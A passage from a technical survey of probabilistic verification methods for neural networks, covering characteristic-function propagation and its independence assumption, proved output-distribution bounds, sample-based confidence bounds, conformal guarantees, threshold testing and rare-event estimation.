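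PROVEN and BaB-prob use a region that holds 99.7% of the probability, following the three-standard-deviation rule. Wang and Tsiotras then cut the distribution off at the edge of this region, so their results apply to the truncated distribution. To bound v for the original distribution, a user has to add the missing 0.3%, so a certificate of v ≤ 0.05 after truncation guarantees only v ≤ 0.053 before it. At p = 0.001 the method could never confirm the constraint, because the part left out is already three times the permitted risk. In the running example, all the violating inputs lie outside [−3, 3], so a verifier would correctly report v = 0 for the standard normal distribution truncated to that interval.

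Weng and colleagues apply the formula for the full normal distribution and mark the result as approximate. A claim of 99.99% for normal noise therefore leaves out a probability up to 30 times as large as the stated risk of 0.01%. Their results for bounded noise avoid this problem. The 99.7% must also refer to all the inputs together. A single pixel stays within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time, but 784 independent pixels all do so only about 12% of the time.

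The last qualification is rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a proof about real numbers does not automatically cover a program's arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues say that an implementation must allow for floating-point errors when it adds up branch probabilities. Their paper does not address this, but they say their approach could be extended to do so. Such errors are very unlikely to change the verdict when the risk level is 1% and the margin is clear. They matter more when p is tiny or when millions of small branches contribute to the sum.

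## Computing the output distribution with characteristic functions

Some bounds on v(P) are loose until the algorithm has split the problem many times. Pilipovsky and colleagues (preprint December 2022, revised version published at the L4DC conference in 2023) instead compute the probability distribution of the network's output, layer by layer, and obtain the probability of a safe output from it. The computation needs no splitting and accepts input distributions that some other methods cannot handle. It is exact for the running example, but for most networks with several neurons per layer it is an approximation of unknown accuracy.

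### From the input to the output

The characteristic function of a random number X is

φ(t) = E[exp(itX)] = E[cos(tX)] + i·E[sin(tX)],

where t is any real number, E is the average over the distribution of X, and i is the imaginary unit. If X has a probability density, φ is its Fourier transform. Every distribution has a characteristic function, and no two distributions have the same one. For N(0,1) it is exp(−t²/2).

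Two rules carry characteristic functions through an affine layer, which computes weighted sums and adds biases:

- The characteristic function of aX + b is exp(itb)·φ(at).
- If X and Y are independent, the characteristic function of X + Y is the product of the two separate ones.

The ReLU step starts from an identity that one can check separately for positive and negative X:

2·exp(it·ReLU(X)) = 1 + exp(itX) + sgn(X)·(exp(itX) − 1),

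where sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X. To average both sides, one needs the average of sgn(X)·exp(itX). The Hilbert transform provides it:

H(φ)(t) = (1/π) ∫ φ(s)/(t − s) ds.

The integral leaves out a small symmetric interval around s = t, which then shrinks to nothing. The integral of sin(ux)/u over all u is π for positive x and −π for negative x, so dividing by a frequency and integrating recovers the sign of x. The average of sgn(X)·exp(itX) is i·H(φ)(t), and the characteristic function of ReLU(X) is therefore

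ρ(t) = ½[1 + φ(t)] + (i/2)[H(φ)(t) − H(φ)(0)].

*Characteristic function of the positive part of a random variable* (Pinelis, 2013) proved this formula for every distribution of X, and Pilipovsky and colleagues apply it to each neuron.

After the last layer, a formula known as Gil-Pelaez inversion turns the characteristic function φ of the output y back into a probability. For a threshold d,

P(y ≤ d) = ½ − (i/2)·H(exp(−itd)·φ(t))(0).

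This uses the Hilbert transform in the same way. The characteristic function of y − d is exp(−itd)·φ(t), so the transform gives the average sign of y − d, which is P(y > d) − P(y < d). The formula holds for any d where P(y = d) = 0.

The result is the probability that the output lies in one half-space, meaning that it satisfies a single linear inequality. For safe sets with several inequalities, the authors propose analysing each half-space independently. That gives the probability of violating each inequality, but not the probability of violating at least one. If each of two inequalities fails 3% of the time, at least one fails between 3% and 6% of the time, so the analysis can't determine whether the network meets a risk level of 5%.

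In the running example, f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) with x from N(0,1), every step has a closed form. The ReLU formula gives

ρ(t) = ½ + ½·exp(−t²/2)·[1 + i·erfi(t/√2)],

where erfi is a standard function related to the normal distribution. This is a special case of a formula for any normal preactivation in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026). The constant ½ is there because ReLU(x) equals exactly 0 half of the time. The output has the characteristic function exp(3it)·ρ(−t), and inversion at 0 returns v = 0.00135, the correct value.

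### Inputs without a mean

The method's main advantage is that it needs no moments, such as a mean or a variance. The standard Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), has neither because its tails are too heavy. Its characteristic function is exp(−|t|). This function has a kink at zero, so it lacks the derivatives there that would give the moments, but the method doesn't use those derivatives. Cauchy noise occurs in some sensing and imaging applications. In the running example, replacing the normal input with a standard Cauchy input raises v from 0.00135 to 0.102.

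Pilipovsky and colleagues point out that PROVEN, the linear-bound method of Weng and colleagues, and two other methods that rely on moments would not work on such inputs. But PV, the branch-and-bound algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, only needs the probability of a box, which is easy to compute for independent Cauchy inputs, and its bounds hold with certainty. Sampling does not need moments either. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), by the same four authors and two others, presents a sampling toolbox and tests it on a small network with Cauchy inputs, using 3,800,452 samples. Cauchy inputs are therefore a reason to prefer characteristic functions to PROVEN, but not to PV or sampling.

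An approximation that needs less computation also works for Cauchy inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) replaces each ReLU with its linear approximation at the centre of the distribution. It proves that, for a single normal input, no other normal approximation is closer in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The resulting violation probability can still be unreliable. In the running example, v jumps from 0 to about 0.00135 when the mean of x moves from slightly below zero to slightly above it. This happens because the linearised network changes from always outputting 3 to outputting 3 − x.

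### How accurate the computed probabilities were

The main experiment used 1,000 networks, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. Pilipovsky and colleagues drew the weights and biases uniformly from [−1, 1] and used Cauchy inputs centred at 1 and −1. An output counted as safe if it was at least 0, and the risk level was 0.05. They compared each computed probability with the share of safe outputs among 10,000 random samples.

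The computer stores each characteristic function on a grid of frequencies and replaces each Hilbert transform with a sum of 2M + 1 terms at spacing h. Six of the eight tested settings appear here.

| Grid points | M | h | Average error in probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.0209 | 18.69 s |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.0259 | 17.78 s |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.0254 | 7.26 s |
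| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.0303 | 3.55 s |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.1007 | 0.29 s |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.1009 | 0.03 s |

An average error of 0.02 is large when the permitted risk is 0.05. In the trial described earlier (23.6% safe, against 27.9% by sampling), the error was about twice that average. For a network whose true probability is near 95%, an error of this size could easily reverse the verdict.

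On these networks, the plain sampling used to produce the reference values was both more accurate and faster than the method. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most half a percentage point, and running 10,000 inputs through a ten-neuron network takes a small fraction of a second.

The authors also tried a network with two normally distributed inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and one run took 15.28 seconds. They gave no average error, but plotted the computed distributions of the first three neurons in each hidden layer, which follow the sampled ones closely except near zero. They attribute the deviations to the jump at zero that every ReLU creates, where their numerical method performs poorly, and note that the errors carry over into later layers. The paper also compares the method with scenario optimisation, a sampling technique, and proposes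 minimising p as future work.

### Neurons in a layer are not independent

The preprint states that it propagates the distribution "without any loss of accuracy" and that the remaining error should disappear if the numerical computation is exact. This is not true in general, because the algorithm multiplies the characteristic functions of dependent neurons.

For a vector, the correct affine rule uses the joint characteristic function, which has one frequency for each component. The ReLU formula applies to only one neuron at a time. After the first hidden layer, the algorithm has a separate function ρₗ for each neuron l and no record of how the neurons vary together. It computes the characteristic function of the next weighted sum, b + Σ wₗxₗ, as exp(itb) times the product of all ρₗ(wₗt). This is valid if the neurons are independent, but neurons in the same layer usually share inputs. Storing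 the joint function would avoid the problem, but ten neurons with 10,000 grid points per axis would require 10⁴⁰ values.

The published version states the product rule for sums without mentioning independence. In their 2025 work on BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras state that the method assumes independent neurons in each layer, and they call it impractical for deep and wide networks. Tsiotras is an author of both papers. Li and colleagues say the method "estimates" the safe probability, whereas Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues still say it propagates input distributions exactly.

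A network with two hidden neurons shows the error that comes from assuming independence. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, where x follows N(0,1). The output is 0 only at x = 0, so the true probability that y = 0 is zero. Each neuron outputs 0 with probability 1/2, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives P(y = 0) = 1/4.

The characteristic functions show the same discrepancy. Both neurons have the function ρ computed above for the running example. Since one of the two neurons always outputs 0,

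exp(it|x|) = exp(it·ReLU(x)) + exp(it·ReLU(−x)) − 1,

and the true characteristic function of y is 2ρ(t) − 1. This agrees with a separate formula that Pinelis gives for the absolute value. The algorithm uses ρ(t)² instead. The difference between the two is (1 − ρ(t))², which tends to 1/4 as t grows. A finer grid cannot remove it, because it is already present in the exact formulas.

The product rule can overstate or understate the violation probability. In the next table, x follows N(0,1), the output is safe if it is at least 0, and all numerical steps are exact.

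| Network | True v | v by the product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − ReLU(x) | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0.0027 | 0.018 |
| 3 − ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(x) | 0.00135 | 0.000011 |

The network with ReLU(−x) meets a risk level of 0.01, but the algorithm rejects it when using the product rule. The error is more serious for the network with two identical neurons, which computes the same function as the running example. The product rule gives a violation probability about 120 times too low, so at p = 0.001 the algorithm would approve this network even though it violates the constraint. The probability is too low because the product rule treats the two neurons as independent, and averaging makes extreme values rarer when neurons are independent but has no effect when they are identical.

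No formula that uses only the single-neuron functions can give the right answer for every pair of neurons. Two copies of ReLU(x) are both 0 half of the time, while ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both 0 with probability zero, yet the individual neurons have the same distribution in both pairs.

The product rule is correct in special cases, such as when each neuron has its own independent input. Thompson and colleagues found a more useful case, in which the weights are random and the input is fixed. They model the weights of different neurons as independent, as is common for Bayesian neural networks, so the neurons are also independent and the product is exact. In their tests, the computed distributions matched those obtained by sampling for layers of 8 to 256 neurons. Their result covers a single layer and gives a probability over weights, not over inputs.

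Randomly drawn networks are probably a mild test of the independence assumption. If the output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, the effects of dependence on the output's spread cancel on average across networks, though not within each one. Training adjusts the weights jointly, so there is less reason to expect cancellation in trained networks. Even random networks do not satisfy the assumption exactly. *On the effect of the activation function on the distribution* (2019) proves that, in ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed input, the second-layer preactivations are dependent at every finite width, although the dependence fades as the layers get wider.

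### What an error bound would have to cover

An estimate of v becomes a guarantee once someone proves that its error on the network in question is at most some number E. The chance constraint then holds whenever the estimate plus E is at most p. An average error over 1,000 random networks cannot serve as E, because the error on the next network may be much larger. For the characteristic-function method, E would have to account for dependence, the frequency grid and the cutoff at high frequencies.

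Dependence is the hardest to bound. If we know only that each of two neurons is 0 half of the time, the probability that both are 0 can be anything from 0 to ½. A useful bound requires information about how the neurons vary together, which the algorithm discards after each ReLU.

The grid matters most for heavy-tailed distributions. On a grid with spacing Δ, output values that differ by 2π/Δ cannot be told apart, because exp(ity) is the same at every grid point. With 10,000 points between −50 and 50, the setting used for the plots in the main experiment, that distance is 628. A standard Cauchy variable is more than 314 away from zero about 0.2% of the time, so about that much probability can be assigned to the wrong output values, which would be too large an error for a risk level of 0.001.

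The cutoff can distort a small violation probability even when everything else is exact. Pilipovsky and colleagues choose it by a rule of thumb that assumes the characteristic function falls to zero at high frequencies. After a ReLU it often doesn't, and in the running example ρ(t) tends to ½. Evaluating the inversion integral only between −50 and 50 gives a violation probability of 0.0021 instead of 0.00135. Between −20 and 20, the range used for the five-layer network, the result is −0.0012, an impossible value for a probability.

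The published paper cites an appendix to the preprint for bounds on the numerical error of the Hilbert transform. The December 2022 preprint has no appendix and leaves the study of how numerical errors propagate to future work. Its online record still listed no revision in April 2024. The numerical method comes from work by Feng and Lin on analytic characteristic functions, which have derivatives of every order. The Cauchy characteristic function has a kink at zero, so error bounds that assume analyticity do not cover the Cauchy inputs in the main experiment.

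### Later methods with proved error bounds

No published work appears to bound the error of the characteristic-function algorithm. Later methods obtain guarantees by tracking which input produced each output, so they need not assume that neurons are independent.

In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) divide the input space, as ProbStar does, into the polytopes on which a ReLU network is linear. They then integrate the input density over the part of each polytope where the output is at most d. If the density is a polynomial on each piece, the result is exact. For other densities, they integrate simpler functions that lie above and below the density, which gives upper and lower bounds on the output's cumulative distribution function. They prove that both bounds converge to the true function as the pieces get finer.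 The method also covers smooth activation functions, by enclosing the network between two ReLU networks.

These bounds require inputs from a bounded box, so for Cauchy or normal inputs a user would again have to add the probability of the tails to the bound on v. The number of polytopes can grow roughly as the layer width raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers, which could mean about 10¹⁷ polytopes for two inputs and five layers of 50 neurons. The experiments used small networks with one to three uncertain inputs. The average gap between the curves was 0.013 on a diabetes dataset with noise on one input, and ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076 on two other datasets. The wider gaps are too large to show whether the risk is below 0.01, but the curves are proved bounds for the network under test, unlike the average errors in the earlier experiment.

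In *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) replace the input distribution with a finite set of weighted points and send each point through the whole function. They then bound the Wasserstein distance between the true and approximate output distributions. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is defined only for distributions with finite moments, so the method excludes Cauchy inputs.

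A small Wasserstein distance also does not guarantee a small error in v, since moving an output slightly can carry it across the safety boundary. If the distance is at most w, then for any margin η > 0,

v ≤ (approximate probability that the output is below η) + w/η.

With w = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the second term alone is 0.01, more than seven times the true violation probability in the running example. w would have to be below 0.001 to confirm p = 0.01 with this margin.

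Both methods assume that the joint distribution of the inputs is known or close to a known one. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives sound bounds when the dependence between the inputs is uncertain.

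## Bounds from samples that hold with a stated confidence

Running the network on random inputs gives a bound on v(P) without analysing the layers, so it avoids loose enclosures and assumptions about dependent neurons. An unlucky sample can make the bound wrong, but the tester decides in advance how small the probability δ of this should be. Together, δ and the risk level p determine the number of samples.

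### Samples without a violation

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from P and none of them violates the safety property. If v(P) were above p, each input would be safe with probability below 1 − p, and all n would be safe with probability below (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can therefore report v(P) ≤ p with confidence 1 − δ if (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

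n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.001:

- With p = 0.001, the ratio is 6.9078/0.0010005 = 6,904.3, so the tester needs 6,905 samples.
- With p = 10⁻⁶, the tester needs about 6.9 million.

For small p the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/p, so a risk level a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many samples.

Networks that meet the risk level often fail this test. The running example has a violation probability of v = 0.00135, well below a risk level of 0.01, but the 688 samples the formula requires are all safe only 39% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a network would need a violation probability of about 0.000075, less than a hundredth of the risk level.

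### Samples with some violations

A less wasteful test allows for violations. If k of the n samples violate the property, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit U is the violation probability at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. If the true v were above U, so few violations would be rarer than δ. For k = 0 the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-violation test again.

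Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit:

v ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Its margin is the same for every k, even though the number of violations varies much less when violations are rare. The table compares the two limits at δ = 0.001. The last three rows use about the number of violations expected in the running example.

| Samples | Violations | Clopper–Pearson limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
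| 6,905 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0224 |
| 6,905 | 9 | 0.0033 | 0.0237 |
| 100,000 | 135 | 0.0017 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,350 | 0.0015 | 0.0032 |

With 6,905 samples, Clopper–Pearson confirms p = 0.01 and Hoeffding does not.

Hoeffding's inequality is still common in recent work. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study controllers with a hidden state that summarises earlier observations. They sample hidden states, use a trained classifier to discard those that could not arise in practice, and count undesired actions among the rest. They apply Hoeffding's inequality once to the classifier's error rate and once to the count, using δ/2 each time. They acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples, because the number grows with the inverse square of the error tolerance. The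 square comes from Hoeffding's inequality, although they attribute the large samples to the complexity of the counting problem. Showing that v ≤ 0.0001 with δ = 0.001, when no sample contains a violation, takes 345 million samples with Hoeffding's inequality and 69,075 with the exact formula.

The step from the classifier to the violation rate is also less well justified than the sampling. The proof assumes that the classifier's error rate limits how far its errors can shift the result. But in one navigation task the classifier accepted only 12.7% of the sampled states, so if it wrongly accepted 1% of all sampled states, these would make up about 8% of the accepted ones.

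### The two probabilities in the statement

In the report "v ≤ 0.001 with confidence 99.9%", p = 0.001 limits the rate of violations among future inputs, and δ = 0.001 limits the rate of false reports over repeated tests. If an unlucky sample produces a false report, running the network on more inputs does not make the report true.

Confusing the confidence with the share of safe inputs can hide most of the risk. After 13,809 samples without a violation, the tester may report v ≤ 0.001 with confidence 99.9999%. A reader who takes 99.9999% as the share of safe inputs expects one violation per million inputs, but the result allows up to a thousand. The error is tempting because extra samples raise the confidence much faster than they tighten the bound p. Doubling the sample from 6,905 to 13,809 makes δ a thousand times smaller if p is fixed, but only halves p if δ is fixed.

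### Order statistics and the conformal guarantee

The tests so far assume a fixed safe set S. Conformal inference instead uses samples to construct a set that contains most outputs. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* documents the version in NNV, a verification toolbox:

1. Draw a first set of samples and compute a centre c and a scale τ for each component of the output.
2. Draw m fresh calibration samples. The score of each is its largest deviation from the centre in any component, divided by that component's scale.
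3. Sort the scores and take the one of rank ℓ, counted from the smallest.
4. Return the box in which every component lies within τ times this score of its centre.

The coverage is the probability that a new output falls inside the box. If the box lies within S, then v(P) is at most one minus the coverage.

The confidence follows from the binomial distribution. Let q be the score that a new sample exceeds with probability p, and assume that ties have probability zero. The coverage is 1 − p or less exactly when the score of rank ℓ is at most q. This means that at most m − ℓ of the calibration scores exceed q. Each exceeds it independently with probability p, so

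P(coverage ≤ 1 − p) = P(B ≤ m − ℓ),

where B follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability p. In VeriVITAL's example, m = 100,000, ℓ = 99,999 and p = 0.0001. About ten scores should exceed q, and the guarantee fails only if at most one does:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ = 0.000045 + 0.000454 = 0.000499.

The coverage therefore exceeds 0.9999 with confidence 0.999501, just above the stated 0.9995. This is the Clopper–Pearson equation for one violation in 100,000 samples.

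*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this two-step guarantee from the usual "marginal" one, which averages over the calibration samples and the new output together. In the example above, a new output falls outside the box with an average probability of 2/100,001, or about 0.00002, but the risk for a particular calibration set can be higher or lower. For m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, VeriVITAL describes the variance of the coverage, 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, as extremely small. However, the standard deviation is 0.00018, which is large relative to the average risk of 0.00025. About 9% of calibration sets give a risk more than twice the average.

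To confirm p = 0.01 for the running example, a tester could fix the rank at 99,100 out of 100,000 beforehand. The coverage then exceeds 0.99 with confidence above 0.999. The lower end of the box is an output of about 0.63, so the box lies within S.

A single score is especially useful for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. If each pixel has a separate certificate, bounding the risk for the whole image requires adding up the risks of all the pixels. For an image of 256 × 512 pixels, a risk of 0.0001 per pixel adds up to about 13, which is useless as a bound because a probability is at most 1. Using the largest deviation over all components as the score gives one guarantee for the whole output.

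However, a box can be much larger than the set of likely outputs. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025) trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, encloses the small network's outputs with certainty, and uses conformal inference only for the difference between the two networks. Hashemi and colleagues found that this approach ran out of time or memory when the noise affected many pixels. They replace the small network with a convex hull around sampled outputs, which needs no training.

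These methods mark pixels as "robust", which Hashemi and colleagues define as keeping the same label under every permitted perturbation. The samples guarantee only that, with the stated confidence, all the marked pixels simultaneously keep their labels for at least a fraction 1 − p of perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. The calibration applies to one image, so each new image needs its own samples.

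### Testing a threshold

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether v is at most a threshold θ. The user also sets a tolerance η. If v ≤ θ, the tool answers "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ, and if v > θ + η, it answers "No" with the same minimum probability. If v is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

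PROVERO starts with comparisons that need few samples, so it can stop early if v is far above the threshold. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, it needs 4,246 samples to answer "No" when v is 0.3, whereas the paper's general formula requires 55 million to estimate v to within the tolerance. If the first comparisons don't settle the question, the tool tries narrower ones. It divides δ by the maximum number of comparisons so that repeated comparisons do not weaken the confidence.

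A "Yes" from the final comparison certifies only that v ≤ θ + η. Some earlier comparisons can establish that v ≤ θ, but the algorithm runs them only if θ is larger than η, which was never the case in the reported experiments. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, a "Yes" therefore means that v ≤ 0.0011, which is eleven times θ.

The experiments covered 38 image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO returned a definite answer in over 95% of cases, within 10 minutes per image for the smaller networks and about 33 minutes for the larger ones. The worst-case verifier ERAN timed out on all five of the larger networks. These results show how much easier it is to bound the frequency of violations, as PROVERO does, than to rule out every violation, as ERAN tries to do.

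PROVERO's sample sizes are far larger than necessary. At θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, it used a median of 83,121 samples. Consider a single test that draws 10,600 samples and returns "Yes" if at most four are violations. An exact binomial calculation shows that this test gives the same two guarantees. PROVERO uses Chernoff bounds, which are simpler but looser. Its early stopping saves samples mainly when v is far above the threshold.

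### Enumerating safe regions

A bound on v does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ε-ProVe to find the safe parts of a bounded input space. It samples points uniformly from a box. If all are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all violate the property, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and tests each half with new samples, until the sides reach a minimum length ε.

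This test is the same as the zero-violation test. If all n samples from a box are safe, a 1942 result by Wilks gives confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the box is safe, which is the formula above with p = 1 − R. For this bound to hold for all m boxes at once with confidence α, each box needs n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m))/ln R samples. With R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, one box needs 1,379 samples, and 10,000 boxes need 3,216 each. The experiments used 3,500 per box.

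ε-ProVe thus certifies, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the volume of each listed box violates the property. It doesn't certify that the boxes are free of violations. On one ACAS Xu network it listed the entire domain as safe after a single test. A separate formal verifier then established that there were no violations at all. Volume also equals probability only if the inputs are uniformly distributed.

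The theorem also guarantees that the boxes cover much of the safe region, but only if R > 1 − εᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and every input ranges from 0 to 1. With R = 0.995 and the five inputs of ACAS Xu, ε must be at least 0.35. Repeated halving then produces at most 32 boxes. On another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 boxes, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to that run.

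The measured coverage was nevertheless good. On two small networks, the safe share came within 1.75% of the exact value and took under half a second to compute, while the exact calculation took more than three hours. On the ACAS Xu network with 2,462 boxes, ε-ProVe found 97.47% of the domain safe in 26.9 seconds, which gives v ≤ 3.0% after allowing for violations inside the boxes. A million plain samples took 0.6 seconds, and 0.75% of them were violations, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of about 0.78%. ε-ProVe is worth the extra time only if the user needs to know where the safe inputs lie.

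*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* presents RF-ProVe, a 2026 successor to ε-ProVe designed to cover the safe region with fewer boxes. It trains many shallow decision trees on labelled samples and takes the leaves that contain only safe samples as candidate boxes. On DubinsRejoin, a control task with eight outputs, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the safe region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while ε-ProVe covered 85% with 4,929 boxes before it ran into memory problems.

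### Selecting the best result

A tester can draw the samples first and then report the Clopper–Pearson limit U as the risk level p. The confidence accounts for U varying from sample to sample, because U falls below v in at most a fraction δ of repetitions, whatever v is.

The stated confidence may not hold if a developer tests several networks and chooses one that passes. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 networks, all with v slightly above 0.001, on 6,905 separate samples each. Each network has a probability of about 0.001 of passing by luck, so the probability that at least one passes and receives a false certificate is about 63%.

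There are two remedies. The developer can use δ/K for each of K candidates, which raises the sample size to 13,809 for 1,000 networks. This works even if all the networks run on the same inputs. The developer can instead use the first samples to choose a network, then test only that one on 6,905 fresh samples. If that network fails and the developer then tests the runner-up, the developer has to divide δ between the two tests.

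The same applies to choosing the most favourable of K safe sets. Baluta and colleagues also search for the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO returns "Yes", and describe the result as close to the truth with 99% probability. Each test has δ = 0.01, so a search over ten sizes could be wrong up to 10% of the time unless the tester divides δ among them.

RF-ProVe shows how large the effect of selection can be. It uses trees to select boxes in which every training sample is safe. Accepting these boxes without further tests left violations in 3.54% of the selected volume on a lunar-landing task and 3.43% on DubinsRejoin. Testing the boxes on fresh samples before accepting them reduced both figures to 0.3%.

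RF-ProVe's own correction still has two gaps. It accepts a box without fresh samples if the box already contains enough training samples, even though those samples helped select the box. It also uses the full δ for every box. For δ = 0.001, R = 0.995 and 1,024 candidates, a number the paper considers, the boxes' error probabilities add up to more than 1, so there is no guarantee for the whole set. Using δ/1,024 would take 2,761 samples per box instead of 1,379. ε-ProVe corrects for the number of boxes it lists, but a strict correction would also include the boxes it tested and then split. Its 3,500 samples are enough to correct for about 41,000 tests, so its conclusion probably still holds.

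Order statistics allow for one kind of selection without dividing δ. NNV in effect chooses among infinitely many boxes, but they are nested and differ only in size, so the binomial formula already accounts for the choice. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* encloses each neuron's preactivation between the smallest and largest sampled values and assigns this interval the confidence 1 − Rⁿ. That formula is valid when one end is taken from the sample, but here both are, so the probability of failure is Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹. For R = 0.995 and 919 samples, the confidence is 94.4% instead of 99%, so the sample sizes in the paper's basic lemma are too small. Scenario optimisation, a method for choosing designs from samples, extends such calculations to several adjustable parameters.

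### When sampling is the better method

The required number of samples does not depend on the network's size, its architecture or the number of inputs. 6,905 samples suffice for both the running example and a classifier with 50 million hidden units, although each run of the classifier takes longer. A sampling test also runs the actual program, so its results include the effects of rounding errors.

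For moderate risks, few methods do better than sampling. PV, the branch-and-bound algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, took an hour to bound the violation probability of one ACAS Xu network between 1.12% and 1.75%. In about a second, a million samples would give an interval less than 0.1 percentage points wide with 99.9% confidence. PV's bounds hold with certainty, but the sampling interval would still be much narrower at δ = 10⁻⁹.

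The advantage disappears as p gets smaller. Baluta and colleagues report about 0.003 seconds per sample for their largest networks. At that speed and δ = 0.001, a test without violations takes 21 seconds for p = 0.001, almost six hours for p = 10⁻⁶ and 240 days for p = 10⁻⁹. A better formula cannot reduce the number of samples, because with fewer samples a network whose v is just above p would show no violations with probability greater than δ. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso expect that analysing the network's structure can reduce the number. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting change how the samples are drawn.

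The stated confidence also accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from P. Bounds that hold with certainty depend on P as well, but computing them requires a formula for P, whereas sampling can use recorded inputs from an unknown distribution. The recordings must then be independent and come from the conditions in which the network will operate. At 30 frames per second, 6,905 consecutive video frames cover less than four minutes of driving, perhaps on a single road in constant weather. Drawing millions of samples with replacement from 10,000 stored images bounds the violation rate only among those images, not among the inputs the network will meet later.

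## Estimating very rare violations

The sample size needed for a bound on v(P) grows roughly as 1/p, so plain sampling becomes impractical when the tolerated risk p is tiny. Rare-event methods choose inputs so that violations are common, then correct for that choice. They need far fewer runs of the network, but most give an estimate rather than a bound.

Suppose a tester draws n inputs from P and counts the violations. The expected count is nv and its standard deviation is about √(nv), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nv). A relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations, and therefore about 100/v samples, which is 10¹¹ for v = 10⁻⁹. With a million samples, the count is almost always zero whether v is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

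### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which violations are common. Each violating input x then counts with the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) and Q(x) are the two densities, and each safe input counts as zero. The average is correct in expectation:

v(P) = E[(P(x)/Q(x)) · 1(x violates)], with x drawn from Q.

In the running example, f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) with x from N(0,1), a good choice of Q is N(3,1). Half of the draws violate the property, and a draw x has weight exp(4.5 − 3x). About 340 draws give a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs 74,000. The gain grows as violations get rarer. The network 6 − ReLU(x) has a violation probability of about 10⁻⁹, and 690 draws from N(6,1) give the same accuracy.

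These gains depend on knowing where the violations are. The network 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) violates the property for x > 3 and x < −3, so v = 0.0027. Under Q = N(3,1), a draw below −3 occurs about once in a billion. Almost every run therefore gives about 0.00135, half the true value, and repeated runs agree too closely to reveal the error. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because those rare draws have weights of more than 700,000.

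### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. They adapted multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris had introduced in 1951 for problems of particle transmission. Splitting writes one small probability as a product of larger ones. For levels 1, 2 and 3 in the running example,

P(x > 3) = P(x > 1) · P(x > 2 | x > 1) · P(x > 3 | x > 2) = 0.1587 × 0.1434 × 0.0593 = 0.00135.

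The algorithm estimates each factor from its own set of inputs, called particles. With 1,000 particles it works as follows:

1. **Score.** Choose a function that rises as an input gets closer to a violation, such as −f(x). In the running example the score rises with x once x is positive, so one can state the levels in terms of x.
2. **Level.** Draw 1,000 particles from N(0,1) and keep those above 1. About 159 remain, so the first factor is about 0.159.
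3. **Resampling.** Draw from the survivors with replacement until there are 1,000 particles again. Many are now duplicates.
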